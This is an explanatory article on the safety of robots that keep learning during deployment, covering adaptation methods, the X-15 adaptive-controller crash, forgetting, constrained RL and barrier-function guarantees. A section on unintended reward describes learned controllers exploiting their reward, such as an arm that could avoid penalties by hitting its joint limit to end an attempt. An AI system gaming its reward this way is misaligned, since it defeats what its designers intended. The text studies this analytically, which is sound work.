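# Safety and reliability of robots that keep learning while they work in factories, on roads and in care

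## What it means for a robot to adapt during a task

Most industrial robots repeat motions that a person programmed. Some newer robots, including walking robots and some warehouse arms, use controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts the controller by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. Training usually ends before the robot goes to work, but some robots keep changing their behaviour on the job, either because the controller reacts to recent sensor readings or because training continues. Safety assessment was developed for machines that stay the same after testing, and there is no settled way to assess robots that keep changing.

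### Reinforcement learning in one robot

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used a typical set-up to teach a four-legged robot to walk. The robot, a Unitree A1, weighs about 12 kg and has three motors in each leg. The controller receives the *state* 100 times a second, as 30 numbers that give the angle and speed of each of the 12 joints, the tilt of the body in two directions, and which of the four feet touch the ground. It returns an *action*, a set of 12 target angles, one per joint, which a simple motor controller turns into torques. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps states to actions. Here it is a small neural network with a few tens of thousands of *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the policy behaves.

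The *reward* in this case has ten terms. The robot earns points for moving forward, up to a speed of 0.35 metres per second, and loses points for drifting sideways, wasting energy, landing hard, jerking its motors or letting its feet slip. Training adjusts the weights to make the expected total, J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], large. Each r is the reward at one time step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

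When Kumar and colleagues applied all the penalties in full from the start, the simulated robot stood still, because every movement lost it points. They had to begin with very small penalties and raise them gradually. Training took 1.2 billion simulated steps, about a day on a desktop computer, and the robot's falls in simulation damaged nothing.

### Why the conditions do not hold still

A simulator never matches the world completely, and the world changes after training. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a 2021 review by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, mentions payloads of unknown weight, noisy sensors, and other people and machines whose plans the robot doesn't know. Joints also wear, and floors get wet. A difference between the conditions in training and those in operation is called *distribution shift*.

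Some shifts are present before a robot starts a task and others occur while it is working, and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a set of simulated tests for robot arms, is designed to distinguish the two. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind in *LIBERO-MAX*, running fourteen policies through 8,000 pairs of simulated tasks. The two runs in a pair were identical up to a certain moment, when one of them received a single change, such as a moved target, a shifted camera or a new obstacle. Every policy did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points, and the best policy fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. Letting the policies look at the scene more often did not close the gap. The arms were simulated, so these figures do not carry over to any particular product.

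Control engineers had two ways of handling uncertainty long before reinforcement learning reached robots, and Brunke and colleagues compare them. Robust control seeks one fixed controller that can handle every disturbance within a stated bound, while adaptive control adjusts the controller to current conditions. Kumar and colleagues compared learned versions of both in simulation. A policy trained only to be robust succeeded in 62.4% of trials, and one given the true friction, load and motor strength succeeded in 76.2%. Their adaptive policy achieved most of that improvement without being given those values, succeeding in 73.5% of trials.

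### Three kinds of adaptation

*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, distinguishes adjustments that end with the run from changes that the robot keeps. Fixed-weight adaptation belongs to the first group. On-robot learning and fleet learning both leave lasting changes, but in different places.

| Kind | What changes | When | Who can inspect the result before it acts |
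|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-weight adaptation | The policy's record of recent sensor readings, and with it the actions; the weights stay the same | Within a fraction of a second to some seconds | The manufacturer and an assessor can examine the exact weights before release, but not every history the robot will meet |
| On-robot learning | The weights on one individual robot | Over minutes of operation | Nobody, unless the design holds new weights back for a check |
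| Fleet learning | The weights of a policy that many robots share | Whenever a central server sends out a new version | Whoever runs the server, for as long as they wait before sending |

### Fixed weights, changing behaviour

Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method from Kumar and colleagues, is the standard early example of the first kind. The simulator provides 17 numbers, including the friction, the load and the strength of each motor. One network compresses these to eight, which the policy receives along with the robot's state. A real robot has no access to the 17 numbers, but it has a record of the commands it sent to its joints and the movements that followed, and the difference between the two depends on the load and the ground. A second network, the adaptation module, uses the last half second of that record to re-estimate the eight numbers ten times a second. It learns to do this in the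 simulator, where its estimates can be compared with the correct values. None of the networks' weights change after the robot is deployed.

To test how the robot adapts, the team poured oil on a plastic sheet and wrapped the robot's feet in plastic. In the run they plot, the feet begin to slip after about two seconds, two of the eight estimates shift, and the robot recovers its rhythm with somewhat higher torque at the knee. It crossed the sheet in 90% of runs. Outdoors, it never failed on sand or mud, and it succeeded in 70% of its attempts at the steps on a hiking trail. It also carried loads of up to 12 kg, its own weight, although it had trained with no more than 6 kg. Each indoor figure comes from five trials. The robot has no camera, and a sudden drop on a staircase or several blocked legs at once could still make it fall.

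Half a second of history is too little to adapt to a larger change, such as the loss of a limb. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (*LocoFormer*, 2025) extended the memory to up to 18 seconds and trained a single policy on a huge variety of randomly generated simulated robots. They then locked one knee of a real four-legged robot while it was walking. It tipped forwards, shifted its weight back, and walked on three legs after two or three seconds. With its lower legs cut off, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before it began to move along with large swings of the thigh. As a two-legged machine without ankle motors, it fell on its first attempt. The record of that fall stayed in memory, and the robot walked stably on its third attempt. Liu and colleagues present these hardware runs as demonstrations and give success rates only for simulation.

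The two-legged robot is the difficult case for an assessor because it behaved differently on its third attempt than on its first, after a fall, even though its weights had not changed. Two robots with identical software can act differently because their last 18 seconds differed. A *frozen policy*, one whose weights do not change after release, can therefore behave in ways that testing did not reveal if the tests did not cover the right histories.

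In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) returned to a short memory of 0.4 seconds. Their adaptation module outputs physical quantities, such as the range of each joint and the mass of the trunk, so a person can check during a trial whether the software has estimated the robot's body correctly. They ran ten trials per condition on a real robot and counted a trial as a failure if the robot fell or a joint moved too fast. When the joints of one front leg were limited to 30% of their normal range, adaptation raised the success rate from 20% to 80%. With a 5 kg load, it raised the rate from zero to 50%. The estimate settles within half a second, but half of the heavy-load trials still failed with adaptation.

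### Retraining on the robot

In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) let the weights themselves change. Their robots have a policy and a *world model*, a network that predicts the next sensor readings and reward. The method builds on DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains the policy largely on the world model's predictions and so needs far less real movement.

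The world model is also used to detect changes. While the robot works, the model predicts the next 15 time steps, and the software later compares the prediction with what happened. The error for each sensor reading is the average of |predicted − measured| over those 15 steps. The average of these errors across all readings is the observation error, and the same calculation on the reward gives the reward error. The software keeps a running mean and standard deviation of both errors and signals a change when either is more than three standard deviations from its mean. The reasoning is that the policy and the world model learned from the same data, so the policy probably handles a situation badly if the model predicts it badly.

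Retraining then starts while the robot keeps operating. The software leaves out experience from before the change, because the robot may no longer behave as it did then. It refits the world model to the new data and trains the policy inside the refitted model.

Deciding when to stop learning is harder than deciding when to start, because no single number shows that the robot has finished. The software waits for the reward, both errors and three internal signals to settle: how well the model predicts the robot's motion, how much the policy is still improving, and how accurately the system estimates its long-run reward. If they never settle, it abandons the attempt.

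Domberg and Schildbach tried this on three systems. A simulated stick figure lost half the gear ratio of one joint. It was mostly walking again within two minutes of simulated time, though it still stumbled occasionally. In a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot used in industry and research, the motors of one hind leg lost two thirds of their speed. The robot tripped repeatedly and sometimes fell, but its gait steadied after an average of about four minutes across nine runs. They also show a run in which the signals never settled.

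The only physical robot was a one-tenth-scale model car. After training in simulation, it drove jerkily on the real track and crashed. Retraining steadied its driving after about eight minutes and ended after about 40,000 steps, a little over half an hour at 20 steps a second. The experimenters then pulled socks over the rear wheels. The car began to spin out in corners, its reward dropped by around a fifth, and the policy learned to drive more slowly.

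The socks also exposed a weakness in the alarm. The prediction of the car's turning rate went badly wrong, but the observation error hardly changed because it averages over every sensor. The lower reward was a clearer signal, but by then the car was already sliding. The experiments tested only sudden changes. With slow wear, the running mean would shift along with the error, so the error might never cross the threshold.

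A robot using reinforcement learning has to make a mistake several times before it can learn to avoid it. Domberg and Schildbach call such unconstrained exploration "most often a dealbreaker" in real deployment. They leave for future work a safety filter, a separate component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would break a safety limit. They also do not try to preserve old skills, so a robot that returns to its former conditions may have to learn them again.

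Other groups have retrained walking robots. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026), a four-legged robot with weight plates on both left calves updated its own policy on board for four minutes. The trials afterwards measured how closely it followed speed commands over three seconds, which is too short to show much about falls. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes an intermediate approach, in which researchers collected about 30 minutes of real data, retrained the policy in a learned model and then put the robot back to work. It succeeded in four of five trials with a 15 kg load and in all five on oiled ground, where the original policy had failed every time. Retraining in a separate stage lets people examine the finished policy before the robot uses it, which was not possible with the model car.

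### Learning across a fleet

Fleet learning moves the retraining to a central server. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how this works with 16 two-armed robots. The robots upload their successes, failures and any human corrections, and the server retrains the shared policy on the pooled record and sends the new version back. In a related system, *SOP* (2026), new weights arrive within seconds to tens of seconds, which is too fast for a person to review the policy, and each robot switches to them at a safe point, such as between two attempts at a task. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which used 96 robots, adds that robots may be running different versions at the same time. All three systems raised success rates on practical tasks such as packing or restocking, but a flaw in the shared policy would reach every robot that downloads it.

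### The policy tested and the policy in use

A test result describes one policy under one set of conditions, so it may no longer apply once the conditions change or, if the robot keeps learning, once the policy changes. Suppose an assessor had approved the model car after its first half hour of learning. Once the socks were put on, the car ran through a series of untested weights while its grip on the floor was at its worst. Brunke and colleagues therefore want guarantees that cover the learning period as well as the resulting policy. European machinery law uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" for such machines.

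Zhou and colleagues ask, after each change, which safety evidence remains valid and what needs checking before the robot moves again. The checks may need to cover more than the policy, because a new policy takes the robot into different situations. A failure detector that engineers tuned on the old policy may miss failures or raise false alarms, and a backup controller may take over when the robot is in a position from which it cannot recover. Going back to the earlier weights is only a partial remedy because, as Zhou and colleagues note, it cannot repair a mechanical fault or restore the friction of the floor. The earlier policy would then be running in conditions in which nobody had tested it.

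### Factory, road and care

How much an untested policy matters depends on who is near the robot and whether the robot can simply stop. Engineers use the term *safe state* for a condition in which a robot poses no unacceptable danger, and the usual example is standing still.

Stopping is often a good option in a factory. The people nearby are mostly trained adults, the employer controls the floor, and an arm that halts normally does no further harm. Exceptions include an arm that has trapped someone's hand and a legged robot that topples when its motors cut out. Domberg and Schildbach suggest that an inspection robot with a damaged joint should adapt only enough to reach a safe zone and wait there for a mechanic, because further experiments could worsen the damage or endanger nearby equipment.

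A vehicle on a public road moves among strangers, including children and cyclists, who have not been trained to deal with it or agreed to the risk. Stopping in a fast lane creates a new hazard. The nearest safe place to stop may be a lay-by several hundred metres ahead, and the vehicle has to drive there using whatever policy it has at that moment.

In care, the person is often touching or wearing the robot and may be too frail to move away or reach a stop button. A powered artificial knee that locks or goes slack mid-step can make its wearer fall. Stopping can also be unsafe, as when a feeding arm freezes with the fork in someone's mouth. Designers also have some of their best reasons to let a robot adapt in care, because movement varies from person to person and changes when someone is tired.

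## How adapting controllers fail: an accident, control theory and learning experiments

Aircraft flew with self-adjusting controllers decades before robots learned to walk by trial and error. On 15 November 1967 one of these aircraft, a rocket-powered X-15 research plane, broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident up to 2014 in which a vehicle with adaptive flight control lost its crew. The controller adjusted only a few numbers and had no neural network, so engineers could later work out much of what its adjustments did.

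### The X-15 crash of 1967

The X-15 flew from ordinary air to the edge of space, where a tail movement that would turn it sharply in dense air had almost no effect. The third X-15 had a controller called the MH-96, which compensated by changing its *gain*, the amount of control movement it applied for a given error. A high gain makes an aircraft respond crisply, but if the gain is too high, each correction overshoots and must be followed by another in the opposite direction, so the aircraft oscillates.

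According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised its gain until the controls were on the verge of instability, then kept the resulting small oscillation below a preset size. The rule amounts to lowering the gain when y = |Gδ| − k is positive and raising it when y is negative. Here δ is the controller's output, G is a filter that passes only the frequencies at which instability should first appear, and k is the largest oscillation the designers would accept.

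The method worked well for years. Over 65 flights, NASA found that the aircraft responded in nearly the same way in almost all aerodynamic conditions, and the designers had not needed accurate aerodynamic data in advance. Pilots generally did not notice when electronic parts failed, partly because the gain compensated. This helps in flight, but it can also hide a fault. There were two other weaknesses: pilot commands and stray signals could lower the gain at the wrong moment, and the gain sometimes rose past the stable limit, after which the aircraft's motions grew.

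Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstructed the last flight second by second.

| Time after release | Event | Main factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | Arcing in a wing-tip experiment disturbs the electrical system for almost three minutes | Electrical |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights, and ground control lets the flight continue | Electrical, ground control |
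| 1 min 33 s | A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre goes beyond its intended angles, and the nose begins to drift to the right | Unreliable control |
| 2 min 58 s | Adams takes manual control of the small steering rockets but leaves the MH-96 engaged | Pilot, display |
| 3 min 54 s | Adams reports a spin | Several |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft leaves the spin after three turns and enters an upside-down dive | Several |
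| 4 min 30 s | The MH-96 begins to swing the control surfaces between their limits at full speed | Adaptive controller |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft begins to break up | Adaptive controller |

Barshi and colleagues trace the start of the accident to the arcing, not to the adaptive controller. The arcing came from equipment that managers had not required anyone to test for flight conditions. One cockpit instrument showed different quantities in two modes, and Adams's control movements suggest that he was reading it in the wrong one. Ground control had clear signs of a malfunction but still told him he was in good shape. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also connects the electrical and instrument failures to Adams's decisions. The original investigators had speculated that he was disoriented, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected the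 climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

The controller contributed at the end of the accident. Its gain had risen to the maximum at high altitude, and engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near that setting. The oscillation began after Adams had got out of the spin, and the resulting loads destroyed the aircraft 17 seconds later. Barshi and colleagues think he would probably have prevented the oscillation by switching the MH-96 off when he took manual control.

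Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, asked how the controller and the aircraft together became unstable, and what a modern design would have done. In their simulation, described in the 2008 paper *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, they assumed that the electrical fault removed 80% of the effect of the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin, while the MH-96's gain oscillated. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or Adams's recovery from the spin.

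Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with an adaptive controller that had a proof of stability, and the simulated aircraft completed its manoeuvre. They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. The simulation can't support that conclusion, because the 80% loss was their own estimate of the arcing's effect and the new controller had a term for exactly that kind of loss. A better controller also would not have changed the confusing display or the decisions on the ground.

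### Two ways for an adaptive rule to go wrong

By the 1980s control theorists had proved that some adaptive controllers were stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew the form of the machine's equations and lacked only the numbers in them. In 1985 Charles Rohrs and three colleagues showed in simulation that such controllers could become unstable when the equations left out part of the machine's behavior.

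The machine in their example looks simple. Its output y, which the controller should hold at zero, follows dy/dt = −y + 2u, where u is the control input. If the controller applies u = −ky, with gain k, the equation becomes dy/dt = −(1 + 2k)y. The error then decays towards zero for every positive k, and a larger k makes it decay faster, so an adaptive rule that keeps raising k seems safe.

In real machines, motors also take time to respond and parts bend. Rohrs and colleagues added a small lag of roughly an eighth of a second to represent this. The standard stability test for the complete machine then requires 229 + 458k < 31 × 259, which gives k < 17.0. Around that gain, corrections arrive half a cycle late and reinforce an oscillation of about 2.5 cycles per second instead of damping it. The adaptive rule does not take this limit into account. In the simulations, a command or a small disturbance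 at certain frequencies was enough to make several published controllers raise their gains until the system became unstable.

Gains can also rise slowly while a machine appears to be working perfectly, which engineers call *parameter drift*. A common adaptive rule is dk/dt = γy², where k is the gain, y is the measured error and γ sets the speed of adaptation. Suppose the machine has reached its target, so the true error is zero, but the sensor is slightly noisy. Because the rule squares the error, positive and negative noise both raise the gain, at an average rate of about γσ², where σ is the typical size of the noise. With γ = 1 and σ = 0.1, k climbs from 2 to the limit of 17 in about 25 minutes.

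The underlying trouble is that a machine holding still produces almost no information about itself, so the rule adjusts to noise instead. The usual remedies are these:

- **A dead zone** stops adaptation when the error is small. The designer has to know how large the noise can get, and the controller stops correcting real errors below the threshold.
- **A leak** constantly pulls the gain back down, as in dk/dt = γy² − λk. With λ = 0.001 in the example above, noise alone would settle the gain at 10, which is safe. If the noise doubled, it would head for 40, well past the limit. The leak also drains away gain that the machine really needs.
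- **A fixed ceiling** on the gain works if the designer knows where the limit lies, but the limit depends on the dynamics missing from the model.
- **Deliberate variation** in the commands supplies better data. On a robot, this means shaking the arm or changing its gait to learn about it, which is unwelcome next to a person.

The example has one adjustable number and a limit that takes one line to calculate. A neural policy has tens of thousands of weights and no comparably short way to calculate such a limit, so much of the evidence about how learned policies fail comes from experiments.

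### Damage while exploring

A robot that learns by trial and error tries actions its current policy would not choose, and each one is a physical movement. The clearest physical case here is Domberg and Schildbach's model car, which crashed on the real track. They found that larger changes took longer to learn, with about 40,000 steps for the move from simulation to the real car and 10,000 for the socks on its wheels. A robot therefore explores longest after the changes its policy is least prepared for.

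Josifovski, Gu and colleagues measured the problem on a KUKA industrial arm in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025). The policy controlled two joints and had to bring the end of the arm to a target and hold it there. After training in simulation, it continued learning on the arm with four targets, one after another. It made 100 attempts of up to ten seconds at each target, which is at most about 17 minutes of movement per target.

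The experimenters capped the joints at 20 degrees per second and ended an attempt whenever a joint reached a set angle. These precautions were needed because even the policy taken straight from simulation reached the limits on some targets. When the arm then learned from reward alone, it overshot and hit the limits more often, and the further training did not fix this. When the training also included a safety cost, the arm stayed within the limits on average from the simulated phase onward. Individual attempts could still exceed them, so the hard stop remained necessary.

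### A faulty sensor or a changed world

An adapting robot detects a change when its readings differ from its predictions, but a broken sensor produces the same difference. If the model car's turning-rate sensor started to read 10 degrees per second too high, the prediction error would be the same as if the car had begun to turn faster. Domberg and Schildbach's software could then retrain the world model to expect the false reading and train the policy to steer against a turn that is not happening.

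They altered motors, tyres and the track but never a sensor, so this is inferred from the design, not measured. Policies with fixed weights have a similar weakness. For example, the adaptation module of Kumar and colleagues could respond to a slipped joint sensor as if the load were heavier. Training with random sensor noise, as Josifovski and colleagues did, helps a policy tolerate readings that scatter around the true value, but a constant offset does not average out.

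The closest hardware evidence comes from the X-15, where stray signals in the same frequency band as real oscillations lowered the controller's gain when there was no instability to correct. A second, independent sensor would help to distinguish such signals from real oscillations. Retraining alone cannot distinguish them, because it only makes the predictions fit the readings.

### Forgetting old skills

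A neural network uses the same weights for many situations. Training adjusts those weights to fit the new data, which can make the robot worse at things it learned earlier. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting* when the loss is severe. It happens only when the weights change, so it can affect on-robot learning and fleet learning but not fixed-weight adaptation.

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, measured forgetting in simulated robots that lost legs and later got them back. They compared the reward a robot earned when it returned to an earlier body with the reward it had earned when it last had that body. They divided the drop by the total gain from learning, so 0 means no forgetting and 1 means that all of the gain was lost. For a simulated two-legged runner, a standard algorithm called PPO scored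 0.242. CPO, an algorithm designed to stay within a safety limit, scored 0.588, which means the runner lost more than half of what it had learned.

The KUKA arm shows the same effect on hardware. When it learned one target without protection for older skills, its performance on the others suffered, and it began each new target with much worse performance. Josifovski and colleagues point out that this is especially a problem when conditions alternate, because the robot has to retrain each time. A warehouse robot that works in a cold store at night and a warm hall by day would be an example.

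The amount of forgetting may also depend on how engineers set up the training. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared three types of learning algorithm on automated parking, using four layouts in succession with spaces at different angles. They report that the algorithms were oversensitive to their training settings. A forgetting score from one set-up is therefore weak evidence about forgetting in another.

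### Keeping the skill and losing the safety

In their October 2026 survey, Zhou and colleagues warn against assuming that a robot that forgets less will also remain safer, citing experiments by Coursey and colleagues.

Those experiments used three simulated tasks, with five training runs for each method. In two of them, the two-legged runner and a four-legged "ant" earned reward for running fast, but exceeding a speed limit counted as a safety violation. Every million time steps, they lost a limb or a pair of legs, or got them back. In the third task, a robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and shut a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug in its way.

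The team used *elastic weight consolidation* to reduce forgetting. After each task, this method estimates how much each weight influenced the policy's actions and then penalises later changes to the influential ones.

| Training method | Forgetting, ant | Safety cost, ant | Success rate, arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 0.022 | 9,181 | 89% |
| Reward only, with old weights protected | 0.008 | 11,062 | 88% |
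| Safety limit during training (CPO) | 0.303 | 886 | 85% |
| Safety limit during training (PPO-Lag) | 0.001 | 1,010 | 12% |
| Safety penalty in the reward, with old weights protected | 0.051 | 312 | 14% |

Protecting the old weights cut the ant's forgetting by almost two thirds, but the safety cost rose by about a fifth. That rise is smaller than the spread in the results, so it does not show that the protection made the ant less safe. On the two-legged runner, the same protection left forgetting unchanged, and the safety cost fell by about an eighth. In these experiments, less forgetting did not reliably bring more safety.

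The method protects whatever weights produced the earlier behaviour, so if the robot earned reward by speeding, the method preserves the speeding. This conflict is unusually direct in the two running tasks, which reward speed while the safety rule limits it. A robot that has forgotten how to run is slow and therefore obeys the limit. In a task where safe movements are also effective, remembering the skill might preserve safety too.

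The team also tried giving less protection to weights associated with violations, so that later training could overwrite them, but the ant's safety cost stayed at about 11,200. The methods with an explicit safety term had much lower safety costs. PPO-Lag had a low safety cost and almost no forgetting on the ant, but it completed only 12% of the arm's tasks. CPO completed 85%, with a considerably higher safety cost than PPO-Lag on the arm.

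CPO also had trouble when the task changed. Its safety cost jumped when the arm switched from the faucet to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same, and jumped again when the arm later returned to the button. An assessor who looked only at the average over a whole task could miss these jumps. The tests were also easier than real operation in one respect, because the software had access to the timing of each task change.

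*SafeAdapt* (2026) presents a method for limiting how far a policy can change. It showed that, in problems with a finite number of states and actions, a policy learning a second task could lose its safe behaviour on the first under both ordinary retraining and elastic weight consolidation.

Tests on the physical KUKA arm support the same point. In one condition, Josifovski and colleagues used elastic weight consolidation to keep the policy close to its original form but trained it only to increase reward. The arm's reward improved slightly, but it still overshot its targets and ran into the safety limits.

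### Losing the ability to learn

Elastic weight consolidation protects a policy against forgetting, but as Coursey and colleagues used it, the method adds another penalty after every task, so the weights become harder to change as the robot gains experience. Eventually the policy may be unable to adjust to a change that it could have handled earlier.

Mixing old experience into the training data can also hurt performance. On the two-legged runner, it reduced forgetting from 0.242 to 0.173, but the final reward was only 505, compared with 2,079 for plain PPO. The runner also had a low safety cost, mainly because it ran so slowly. Judged only on forgetting and safety cost, this would look like one of the better methods.

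On the real KUKA arm, protecting the old weights slowed adaptation, so where the original policy did badly, the protected policy took longer to become safe. Domberg and Schildbach discard old experience for a similar reason. A car that kept training on data from before the socks might take corners too fast for longer.

A network can also become less able to learn because it has been training for a long time, even without any such protection. Researchers call this *plasticity loss*. The experiments with the runner and the arm did not measure it separately, and they were short compared with the working life of a robot.

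### Reward earned in an unintended way

A reward is a formula for what the designer wants, and a policy can score well on it through behaviour the designer did not intend. The model car earned reward for speed and lost reward for hitting the edge of the track, but there was no penalty for coming close to the edge. Once it could no longer gain much by driving faster, it began to take corners more tightly. This was good racing, but a designer who also wanted the car to keep a margin from the wall would have had to include that margin in the reward.

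The KUKA arm's reward at each step was minus its distance from the target, and training on this alone taught it to speed up and overshoot. The reward also had a loophole, because an attempt ended when a joint reached its safety limit, which stopped the loss of points. If the arm was 0.3 metres from the target with 60 steps left, staying there would lose 60 × 0.3 = 18 points, while running into the limit would lose none. Josifovski and colleagues attribute the safety-limit violations to speed and overshooting, not to this loophole, but their separate safety penalty closes it by deducting the 18 points that the arm would have avoided losing.

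Adding a safety cost can cause the opposite failure. It made the KUKA arm slow down near some targets or avoid approaching them, because they lay close to a joint limit. Under a strong penalty, the simulated arm with the coffee mug incurred little safety cost but finished only 14% of its tasks. Similarly, the simulated walking robot of Kumar and colleagues stood still under full penalties.

The balance was better in a second experiment on the KUKA arm, in which the robot had to grasp a box without hitting its stand. Josifovski and colleagues combined a collision penalty with protection for the old weights. After retraining, the success rate rose from 20% to 60%, with no collision penalties in the final tests, though these results are averages over only five training runs.

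## What can be proved about a policy that changes

A few training runs can show that a method usually keeps a robot within its limits, but the robot may still exceed them in the next run. A mathematical proof can cover every run if its assumptions are true. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of guarantee. At the strongest, the robot meets a safety condition at every moment. At the middle level, it meets the condition with at least a stated probability. At the weakest, training only encourages safety, for example by limiting how much the robot violates the condition per run on average.

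### Limits on average cost

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning uses a *constrained Markov decision process*. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version has a safety cost as well as the usual reward, for example 1 for each time step in which the robot is too close to a person and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy π with the largest expected reward J(π) among those whose expected total cost per run, J_C(π), is no more than a limit d.

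Because the limit applies to an average, it permits individual accidents. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but one run in ten has a cost four times that budget.

They then tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, running each trained policy 100 times and averaging the cost of the ten most costly runs. That average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also broke the limit on average cost, so their bad runs were unsurprising. CPO, which was also used in the tests with the simulated runner and arm, is more informative because it met that limit on one task. Its average cost there was 19, within the budget of 25, but its ten most costly runs averaged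 139. It also earned a reward of only 2.9, while the best algorithms earned about 25.

Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter methods on that task, but the reward collapsed before the worst runs came within budget. On two simulated running tasks, several methods controlled the worst runs and kept the reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest the results differed because safe runs with a high reward were common in the running tasks but rare among dense obstacles.

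*SB-TRPO* (2025) points out that a rule that must never be broken needs a budget of zero, because any larger budget permits some violations. This matters most where "even a single constraint violation can be catastrophic" (*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A zero budget is easy to specify, but a learning algorithm estimates the cost from a limited number of runs, so it can't confirm that a rare accident has a probability of exactly zero.

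There is also a theorem about what happens when the policy changes. In CPO, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced, each update may change the policy's action probabilities only by a small amount δ. They proved that the new policy then satisfies

J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)².

Here γ discounts later costs as it does later rewards, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, from letting the new policy choose one action before the old policy resumes. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is 1,400ε. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once ε is above about 0.07. The bound explains why small updates are safer, but it rarely gives an assessor a usable number.

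The theorem also assumes that the robot's environment is the same before and after the update, so the jump in CPO's safety cost when the simulated arm moved from the faucet to the button did not contradict it. Coursey and colleagues define a stricter goal for robots that keep learning, which requires the policy to stay within the cost limit on the current task and every earlier one.

### Barrier functions

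A *barrier function* provides a guarantee for every moment. Engineers choose a function h of the robot's state x that is zero or positive when the robot is safe and negative when it is not. They also need a model of the robot, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, f describes how the state changes on its own and g describes the effect of the command. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) gives the condition that each command must meet:

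∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero when h is zero and grows with h, so the safety margin may shrink quickly while it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. If a robot starts with h ≥ 0 and its commands always meet the condition, h never becomes negative and the robot stays in the safe set. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) calls this property *forward invariance*.

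The theorem is useful for learning robots because it does not depend on how the controller works. As stated in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019), it covers any controller that varies smoothly enough with the state and always picks a permitted command. If a safety filter replaces each of the policy's forbidden commands with the nearest permitted one, the policy can retrain freely and the proof still applies.

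The filter's weak point is the model it relies on. Suppose a mobile robot moves at 1 m/s towards a person standing 0.8 m away. A natural barrier function is h = d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the person, v is the robot's speed and a is the braking it can achieve. The second term is the stopping distance, so h is the gap that would remain after an emergency stop. With braking of 2 m/s², h = 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55 m. During full braking, the distance to the person and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays at 0.55 m until the robot stops.

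On a slippery floor that limits braking to 0.5 m/s², the stopping distance is 1 m and the true value of h is −0.2 m. The proof is correct but assumes braking at 2 m/s². The filter uses the same figure, so it calculates a margin of 0.55 m and may let the robot continue. If the filter waits until the calculated margin is zero, the robot starts braking 0.25 m from the person and hits them at 0.87 m/s. Even full braking from 0.8 m away would have ended in a collision at 0.45 m/s.

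The formula also assumes that the person stands still. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s covers 0.7 m in the half second the robot needs to stop on a dry floor, which is more than the margin. A more conservative barrier function would include the person's speed, but would then depend on an assumption about how fast people walk.

### Reachable sets

Finding a suitable h is difficult for a complicated robot. *Reachability analysis* instead computes R(t), the set of all states the robot might be in at time t. It starts with the states the robot might be in now and applies every disturbance that the model allows. A planned movement passes if R(t) contains no unsafe state at any time during the plan and the robot can remain safe afterwards, usually by stopping.

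In *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski (2024) explains that engineers who verify a whole policy in advance must cover every situation it might meet and repeat the work after every update. They can instead check individual actions during operation, starting from the vehicle's actual state. Retraining the policy does not invalidate this kind of check. Krasowski ran two such approaches on hardware to confirm that the calculations were fast enough.

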